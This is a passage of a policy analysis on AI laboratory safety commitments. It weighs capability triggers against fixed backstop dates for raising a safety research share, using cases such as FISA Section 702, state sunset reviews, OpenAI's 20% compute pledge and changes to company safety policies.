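The expiry date of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is still unsettled. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a separate court order for each target. It was due to expire on 20 April 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and Congress moved the date to 12 June. The House voted 235 to 191 to extend it to April 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the extension, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to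 Renew Section 702?*

Section 702 then lapsed for the first time since it passed in 2008. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to hold votes on reforms. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) emphasises President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, after which Democrats opposed an extension.

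Collection continued despite the lapse. Court orders issued earlier remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year order in March. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until about 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

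Clayton and two other senior officials nevertheless asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, while civil liberties groups wanted a separate debate and a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. The question was unsettled as of 18 November, the latest date covered by *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which was published on 4 December. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the law before his own party took control of Congress in January. He expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

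Because of the transition rule, Congress's inaction did the agencies little harm for another nine months. A similar rule could weaken the laboratory's promise. If projects already under way on the third anniversary could keep their labour, the laboratory could start several long ones the month before, and hardly any labour would move to safety work when the date arrived.

### What happens when states review their agencies

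Many American states apply sunset clauses systematically. An agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it, usually after a review. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted the results in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives totals for that state since 1977, which partly overlap with theirs:

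| Reviews | Total | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven states | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7% |
| Texas, including agencies merged or moved elsewhere | 603 | 96 | 16% |

Ohio raises the average because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Across the 11 states, legislatures renewed 79% of what they reviewed. To see how many renewals came with changes, Baugus and Bose looked at 15 reports, a sample they call nonscientific. Five statutes continued without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations. Legislatures abolished two and deferred a decision on one.

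An older survey had similar results. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, collected questionnaires from all 35 states that then had sunset laws. The survey found that since 1976 they had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies and terminated 271 boards and agencies, about 18% of the number reviewed.

Even when an agency closes, its work may continue. In 2025 Texas abolished its Lottery Commission by declining to pass a renewal bill, but a separate law moved the lottery to another agency. Governors have also called special sessions to prevent unintended closures. The Texas Comptroller describes one in 2009 to save the transportation department and another in 2017 to save the Texas Medical Board and four mental health licensing boards.

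A legislature can remove the default as well as the date. North Carolina dropped automatic termination in 1981, and by 2014 five states had repealed their sunset laws. The workload was probably one reason, since half the states in Stephens' survey complained that reviews took too much time.

A high renewal rate doesn't prove that legislatures are weak, since most agencies presumably do something useful. Stephens considers the number of terminations the wrong measure of success, because a review can improve an agency without closing it. But the survey also found that legislators rejected reviewers' recommendations mainly because of pressure from professional associations. A third of respondents heard only from licensed professionals about sunset issues. Members of a regulated profession have strong reasons to attend a hearing, while everyone else gains only a little each from reform. A laboratory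 that wanted a later date would have the same advantage over the public.

A Postponement strengthens the incentive to game even when it is only likely. In the earlier gaming example, the break-even delay was 1.5 years, so with a three-year date gaming was worthwhile only if the capability arrived in the first 1.5 years. If the laboratory expects a four-in-five chance of an extra year, roughly the renewal rate in the 11 states, its date is on average 3.8 years away, and gaming is worthwhile if the capability arrives in the first 2.3 years. With an average wait of four years for the capability, the chance of that rises from 31% to 44%.

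### Promises that companies can rewrite

Legislators must win a vote to move a date, but a company can usually change its own safety policy without anyone's consent. All 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025 provide for updates. Eight of them set conditions for halting development, which the companies could remove in an update.

Anthropic's original scaling policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky's reason was that the commitment created pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown.

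Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher partly accepts Kaplan's point and concludes that the old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic. But Gallagher sees this as a reason for binding rules on every company.

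Karnofsky's argument is more troubling for the laboratory's promise. A rule that tempts people to misread their own tests may be worse than a weaker rule they would apply honestly. A backstop date would reduce that temptation, but the commercial pressure would remain. A laboratory that could no longer gain by disputing the measurement would have more reason to change the date.

Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 was voluntary, so it is not a return to the old pledge.

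xAI missed a date without formally moving it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety policies, and xAI set itself a deadline. In February 2025 it released a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher records no explanation from xAI for the delay. The commitment was voluntary, so nobody could impose a penalty.

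In xAI's favour, the August policy contained numerical limits that outsiders could check, and METR notes that most companies rely less on such benchmarks. A late policy with clear limits may be more useful than one published on time without them. But the February draft shows how easily a company can produce something by a deadline without fulfilling its promise. The laboratory's 30% share in year three is harder to meet with a token effort than a duty to "begin expanding safety research", which a single new project might satisfy.

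### Making a date harder to move

The simplest protection is a rule that the parties may bring the date forward but never push it back. If AI progressed faster than expected, they could move the date from year three to year two. An outside auditor could enforce the rule by treating any later date as void, provided that the laboratory had given the auditor that authority. The rule fails if the laboratory can amend it, so it must also prohibit changes to its own wording. Because the parties can't postpone the date, they may choose a later one at signing or hesitate to bring it forward.

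A notice period blocks last-minute changes. For example, a commitment could require the laboratory to announce any postponement at least 12 months before the date. Anyone could check the timing, and the auditor would ignore a late announcement. Both the 2009 delay of American digital television and the postponement of the EU's AI Act became law six days before the old date. Even a one-month notice requirement would have ruled them out, but lawmakers could have waived it by passing another law. In a private promise, the main risk is that the laboratory announces a postponement early in case it needs one, before anyone knows whether a delay makes sense. Requiring evidence with the announcement would discourage that.

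An outside body, such as an auditor, a regulator or a panel chosen by both sides, could rule on requests to move the date. This would take the decision away from the party that gains from delay, but the body might rarely refuse. American regulators granted 92% of television stations' requests for more time to begin digital broadcasts. The state reviews suggest that one reason is that officials hear mostly from those they regulate. The body therefore needs funding from outside the laboratory and a duty to hear critics before it decides. If it has not decided by the date, the date should stand, so that the laboratory cannot gain a delay by keeping the body busy.

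Gallagher offers financial auditing as a model for outside control. In the United States, a nonprofit board writes accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies do not write the rules for their own audits. AI has no comparable body, which is a serious obstacle to outside control.

A contract would let another party go to court if the laboratory ignored the date. The choice of that party matters because the parties to a contract can usually agree to amend it, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they dropped AGI as the end point for certain payments. A rival laboratory with the same duty would be a poor choice, since both would gain from a delay. A government customer or a safety charity would have more reason to object, though the customer might care more about getting a better product than holding the laboratory to a stricter promise, and the charity might lack money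 for a lawsuit. The contract should also specify the damages, because a court would struggle to put a price on missing safety research.

A statute can bind every laboratory at once, which would answer Kaplan's complaint about competitors. Regulators or public prosecutors would enforce it. But the statute has to contain the date itself. California's SB 53 leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, and Gallagher objects that existing law does not stop a company from weakening its commitments. A company could not move a date set in the statute, but the legislature could, as the AI Act shows. Congress could also override a state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks in their place.

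The weakest protection, and the easiest to set up, is a public record of every request to move the date. It should include failed and withdrawn requests, along with the reasons and evidence. Journalists, customers, employees and investors would have to enforce the commitment. The Midas Project already tracks changes to company policies in this way, and its record made the cases in Gallagher's article easy to find but did not prevent them. Anthropic made its change openly and gave reasons, so publicity alone would not have kept the pledge in place. A record is still worth keeping alongside stronger rules, because it would let outsiders see how often an approving body grants requests.

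Each of these rules has to apply to the whole promise, including the 30% and the definition of safety research, not only the date.

### Room to correct a bad date

The parties choose the date knowing little about how fast AI will progress, so they may choose badly. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes as a defender of SB 53's light touch, argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. It may also change too fast for the parties to choose the best date. If the date becomes outdated, a laboratory stuck with it might do useless work, or abandon the whole promise instead of asking for a small change.

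The earlier worked example can be used to estimate the benefit of correcting the date. It assumed an average wait of four years for the capability and a trigger that catches four arrivals in five, which put the best date at 3.2 years after signing. If the parties learn soon after signing that the average wait is really eight years, the best date becomes about 6.5 years, and keeping the old one adds 0.6*a* to the expected harm, where *a* is the harm from a year of early duty. If the average wait is really two years, keeping the old date adds 0.4*a*. The example therefore gives no reason to allow changes in only one direction. That reason has to come from the laboratory's incentives, since the laboratory would ask for a later date whether or not the evidence supported one.

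Those incentives matter a great deal. Take the trigger that catches nine arrivals in ten, and suppose the laboratory knows from the start that it can turn a three-year date into a four-year one:

| Laboratory's behaviour | Expected cost, three years | Expected cost, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Never games the trigger | 2.2*a* | 2.1*a* |
| Games it whenever that pays | 4.8*a* | 6.9*a* |

The extra year does slightly more good than harm if the laboratory is honest, but if it games the rules, the extra year adds more harm than two years of early duty would. Parties who cannot tell which kind they have would need to be about 95% sure the laboratory is honest before giving it the extra year.

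An extension is less dangerous if the laboratory can't count on getting it. The promise could allow a single postponement of at most one year, if the laboratory requests it 12 months ahead and an outside body approves it. The limit on the total matters because short extensions add up, as they did for the PATRIOT Act powers. The laboratory would have to show that its AI systems still led far fewer than half of its research projects. High costs or faster competitors would not be grounds for a delay, since the parties knew about both when they signed. The safety share could still rise to 20% on the original date, so a postponement would delay only half of the increase.

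## Which weaknesses of dates and triggers remain

A laboratory that asks for a later date may be right, because the forecast behind the original date can become outdated. A working trigger compensates for a date that turns out to be too late, but it cannot postpone one that is too early.

### Forecasts that move after signing

Forecasts of AI progress have shifted by a year or more within months, in both directions. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), users of the public forecasting site Metaculus predict when a single system will pass a set of varied tests. At the end of August 2025, their median prediction was 19 April 2027. By late July 2026, it had slipped by 16 months to August 2028. Three months after that, Metaculus showed 3 September 2027.

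Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved the other way. He forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in about three months his median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

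The two forecasts concern different milestones, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a date can look too late or too early after signing. If the laboratory had used Kokotajlo's median at the end of 2025 and chosen late 2029, by spring 2026 its date would have been more than a year later than his new median. A working trigger would start the commitment if the capability arrived during that gap. If the laboratory had instead used the Metaculus median of August 2025, it would have chosen April 2027, which by July 2026 would have looked 16 months too early. The trigger could not correct that error, because the commitment would start on the fixed date even if the capability had not arrived.

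Small changes in a forecaster's assumptions can move a date a long way. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and judged that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. With the five-month doubling time but a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

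If the parties tied the date to a live forecast to keep it current, it could move too much for anyone to plan around. A date tied to the Metaculus median would have moved 16 months later and then almost a year earlier. The forecast may also be out of date. In late October 2026, a quarter of the probability on Metaculus was still on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Either some forecasters had not revised old predictions, or they thought an existing system might qualify.

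Drafters should also check what a forecast assumes. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have described progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. A laboratory that expects regulation would need a later date than those forecasts give.

### False alarms and the cost of testing

A backstop date does not prevent false alarms, but it can reduce how much of an early start is due to them. In the earlier false-alarm case, the duty started four years early. A three-year date would have started it two years early even without the alarm, so the alarm would account for only the other two years.

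A date also lets drafters choose a stricter trigger, because it limits the harm if testing misses the capability's arrival. For instance, drafters could require two independent tests to agree, which would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. The duty would then depend more on the date, which protects least when progress is fast.

Under a trigger alone, the laboratory must keep paying for tests until the trigger fires. With the three-year date and a test every six months, it needs at most five rounds, because the commitment takes effect on the third anniversary regardless of any test result that day. Adding a date therefore reduces the cost of testing, although a rolling date would remove most of that saving.

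### Waiting for year three

Combining a trigger with a date may also create a weakness that neither has alone, if everyone comes to treat the date as the expected start. The laboratory would sign contracts and plan budgets around the three-year date. If the trigger fired after 18 months, everyone with plans for the remaining 18 months would have a reason to question the test.

A backstop date might slow the response to an AI trigger, but this is still conjecture. Some evidence from other fields supports it. The US Environmental Protection Agency finished its first two hazardous-waste rules only as their deadlines arrived, and Congress and the European Union both postponed dates six days before they arrived. But these bodies had to agree on a text, which takes time whatever the deadline, while an AI laboratory only has to reallocate labour.

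Even with data, it would be hard to confirm that laboratories were waiting for the date. In the worked example, the capability takes four years on average to arrive and the trigger catches four arrivals in five, so the trigger fires before a three-year date only 42% of the time. Honest laboratories would therefore start on the date in 58% of cases, and only a clearly higher share would suggest deliberate waiting.

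A fixed date may also reduce investment in the trigger, because better tests prevent less harm when the date is earlier. In the worked example, *a* is the harm from a year of early duty, and a late year is four times as bad. Suppose better tests raise the chance of catching the capability by ten percentage points. That lowers the expected harm by 2.5*a* with a ten-year date, 0.9*a* with a five-year date and 0.4*a* with a three-year date. Better tests also become less valuable as the date approaches. If new tasks take six months to build, work that begins after month 30 will finish too late to help with a three-year date.

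Spending less on tests for a trigger that matters less is partly sensible. But governments, other companies and researchers use the same tests, and would also lose if laboratories stopped paying for them. Any estimate of how much funding would fall is again a guess, since no laboratory is known to have made a commitment of this kind.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A trigger or a date determines when a duty starts but doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", over four years, on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge applied immediately, so it needed no trigger. OpenAI set up a team for the work under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

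Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said that nobody had explained how to count the 20%, and described three possible readings. The table expresses each as a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023:

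| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |

The largest total is four times the smallest. If OpenAI is allowed to leave most of the work to the last year, nobody can show before July 2027 that it has broken the promise.

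OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company had disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that summer that it would keep the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. In a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced, Altman also promised at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

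In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised the computing power to superintelligence alignment and described safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as additional. OpenAI is right that it did not promise all the computing power to one team, but if it now counts the product work towards the 20%, it has broadened the promise and made it easier to keep. Kahn's sources are good evidence about the team's budget but not about safety work across the whole company. OpenAI's reply to the senators gave no figure for that work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept even the broader promise.

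The base of the percentage matters too. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If its computing power had doubled every year since, that amount would have been 2.5% of its supply three years later. The senators asked about 20% of the company's computing resources, which many readers would take to mean the current total.

A similar ambiguity could weaken the laboratory's promise. If the share only had to average 30% over the fourth year, and total labour stayed constant, the laboratory could leave the share at 10% for nine months and raise it to 90% for the last three. Requiring 30% in every month would prevent that.

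### Counting the safety share

The safety share is the fraction of a laboratory's research labour, human or automated, that goes to safety. There are at least three ways to count it:

| Count | Safety share | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers assigned to safety, divided by all researchers | Automated labour, and whether the staff have enough chips |
| Compute | Chip-hours used for safety research, divided by chip-hours used for all research | Whether the work is any use |
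| Agent hours | Hours AI agents spend on safety research, divided by their hours on all research | How capable the agents are |

A count of staff is not enough to measure how much safety work gets done. OpenAI's team had about 25 researchers, but a shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas, according to one of Kahn's sources. Staff counts will become an even poorer measure as AI systems take over more of the research.

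Agent hours fit the laboratory's promise better, since the promise concerns automated labour, but they are easy to inflate. Suppose the laboratory runs 300 agents on safety, using a small model that costs $2 per agent hour, and 700 on capability research, using its best model at $20 per agent hour. Safety gets 30% of the agent hours but about 4% of the spending. These figures are invented, but any laboratory with both cheap and expensive models could inflate its safety share this way.

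Weighting each agent hour by the computing power it uses would close most of that gap. The laboratory should also report how many chips it allocates to safety experiments, because an agent that can design experiments but lacks the chips to run them is in much the same position as OpenAI's team.

Relabelling can defeat any of these counts. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of automated labour, of which 10 go to safety. It could raise the safety share to 30% without doing any new safety research. One way is to reclassify 20 units of existing work, such as training models to follow instructions more reliably, as safety research. Another is to rename about 67 units of capability research "product development", so that only 33 units still count as research and the same 10 units of safety work make up 30% of them.

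The parties can guard against this by applying one definition to both the old and new shares. If work on following instructions counts as safety in year three, it must also be counted in the share at signing, which would raise that starting share from 10% to 30% and show that nothing had changed. An auditor would need records from the day of signing to compare the two, so the laboratory should hand them over when it signs.

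Projects that serve both safety and capability are harder to classify. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, they all count as capability work. This prevents most relabelling, but it also excludes some real safety research, since a better understanding of how models work often helps to improve them. A laboratory under this rule might avoid such projects even when they are the most useful for safety. Having an auditor sample projects and divide the mixed ones between the two categories would be fairer but would cause more disputes.

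### What a two-year delay costs

Even a laboratory that counts honestly loses safety labour if it starts late. Suppose the laboratory's total automated labour doubles every year and the capability arrives one year after signing, but the trigger is delayed, so the share of automated labour given to safety rises only three years after signing. One unit is the amount of automated labour the laboratory would do in a year at its level on the day of signing.

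After *t* years the total runs at 2^*t* units a year. Between years *s* and *t* it adds up to (2^*t* − 2^*s*)/ln 2 units, and safety receives 10% or 30% of that:

| Share rises to 30% | Safety labour by year 3 | By year 4 | By year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 2.7 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| After three years | 1.0 | 4.5 | 11.4 |

By the third anniversary, the late laboratory has done 63% less safety work than the prompt one. It never makes up the missing 1.7 units, but the shortfall shrinks as a share of the prompt laboratory's total, to 28% by year four and 13% by year five.

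The late laboratory reaches 2.7 units about seven months after the anniversary, so the delay may matter little if safety research consists of many tasks that agents can do in parallel. It matters more if each experiment depends on the last, because more agents cannot then make up for the lost time. Research done in the fourth year also cannot prevent harm in the second or third.

By the same arithmetic, if the capability had not arrived, raising the share after one year would have been unnecessary and would have taken 1.7 units from capability research by year three, about a fifth of what that research would otherwise have received.

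### Smaller steps on several dates

The parties could divide the increase among several dates. Suppose the share rises to 15% after one year, 20% after two and 30% after three, and goes straight to 30% if the trigger fires. If labour doubles every year and the trigger stalls, the laboratory does 1.7 units of safety work by year three instead of 1.0. The steps recover about two-fifths of the safety work that would have been lost to the delay.

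The steps also weaken the incentive to game the trigger, because part of the duty applies during the delay. In the earlier example, with a single three-year date, gaming was worthwhile if the capability arrived in the first 18 months. With the steps, it is worthwhile only if the capability arrives in the first nine months, assuming the value of delay is proportional to the labour the laboratory keeps. If the average wait for the capability is four years, the chance that gaming is worthwhile falls from 31% to 17%.

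The drawback is that if progress is slow, the laboratory will have done the equivalent of nine months of full duty by the third anniversary, before anyone needed it. Some of that early effort is useful, because the first step lets outsiders check how the laboratory counts its safety share while the amounts are small. If a laboratory went from 10% to 15% by relabelling, outsiders could see this two years before the full duty began.

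### A date that evidence can postpone

An exception for slow progress seems a more direct way to fix a date that comes too early. With it, the share would rise in year three unless independent evidence showed that AI systems still led fewer than half of the projects. If the evidence were reliable, this would avoid imposing the duty years before it was needed.

It can also remove the guarantee. Let *M* again be the time at which the trigger fires and *D* the date, and let *E* be the time at which the evidence no longer supports a postponement. The duty then starts at

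*S* = min(*M*, max(*D*, *E*)).

The backstop is meant for the case where the trigger stalls and *M* never comes. The formula then reduces to max(*D*, *E*), the later of the two, with no limit on how long the evidence might last.

The table shows the result in two invented cases. In the stalled case, the capability arrives in year one, but until year six a reviewer mistakenly accepts evidence that it is absent. In the slow case, the capability arrives in year six and the trigger fires immediately.

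| Rule | Stalled trigger | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Year 3 (2 late) | Year 3 (3 early) |
| Postponement without a limit | Year 6 (5 late) | Year 6 (on time) |
| Postponement of at most one year | Year 4 (3 late) | Year 4 (2 early) |

Without a limit, the exception is dangerous because the commitment has no latest possible start. A one-year limit ensures a start by year four, but gives up most of the exception's benefit when progress is slow.

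The wording of the burden of proof matters as much as the limit. As with a rolling date, the laboratory should have to show with a recent, valid test that the capability is absent. If testing stalls, the date still applies.

The evidence for postponement also has to be independent of the trigger. If both rest on the same count of projects, an error that keeps the trigger from firing will also support the postponement. Using different measures helps, but agreement among them can mislead. The AI Futures Project was surprised to find that its three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for an automated coder. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

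### A review after the date

The parties could review the start of the duty afterwards instead of postponing it. If the date starts the duty and the capability trigger has not fired, an outside auditor would have six months to decide whether the capability had arrived. The share would stay at 30% until the auditor reached a decision, even if that took longer than six months, so the laboratory could gain nothing by prolonging the review.

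Suppose the auditor may lower the share to no less than 20% until the trigger fires. If the capability arrives in year six, the laboratory does the equivalent of 1.75 years of unnecessary full duty instead of three. A mistaken review does little damage. In the earlier case, where the capability arrived in year one and the laboratory kept the trigger from firing until year four, such a review would lengthen the two-year delay by the equivalent of three months.

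If the auditor could lower the share to 10%, the date would guarantee only six months of extra safety work. After that, the laboratory would again be bound only by a trigger. The 20% limit keeps part of the floor in place whatever the auditor finds.

The review should also check whether the laboratory has carried out the duty, including how it counts its safety share and whether the work goes beyond renamed old projects. OpenAI's pledge had no such check. This check would be useful whether the trigger or the date started the duty.

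### Removed, reduced, kept or added

The table gives the effect of combining the trigger with a three-year date, without any of these repairs:

| Weakness | Comes from | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay without limit | Trigger | Removed | The duty starts by year three |
| Delay through gaming or disputes | Trigger | Reduced | It can last only until the date |
| False alarms | Trigger | Kept | The date cannot undo an early start |
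| Cost of testing | Trigger | Reduced | The promise needs no tests after year three |
| Unpredictable start | Trigger | Reduced | The latest start is known, but not the earliest |
| Date too late for fast progress | Date | Reduced | A working trigger starts the duty sooner |
| Date too early for slow progress | Date | Kept | The trigger cannot postpone the date |
| Postponement under pressure | Date | Kept | Whoever can amend the promise can move the date |
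| Duty unmet or met by relabelling | Both | Kept | The rule settles only when the duty starts |
| Date becomes the expected start | Combination | Added (conjecture) | People may plan around year three |
| Less investment in the trigger | Combination | Added (conjecture) | Better tests save less when a date limits the delay |
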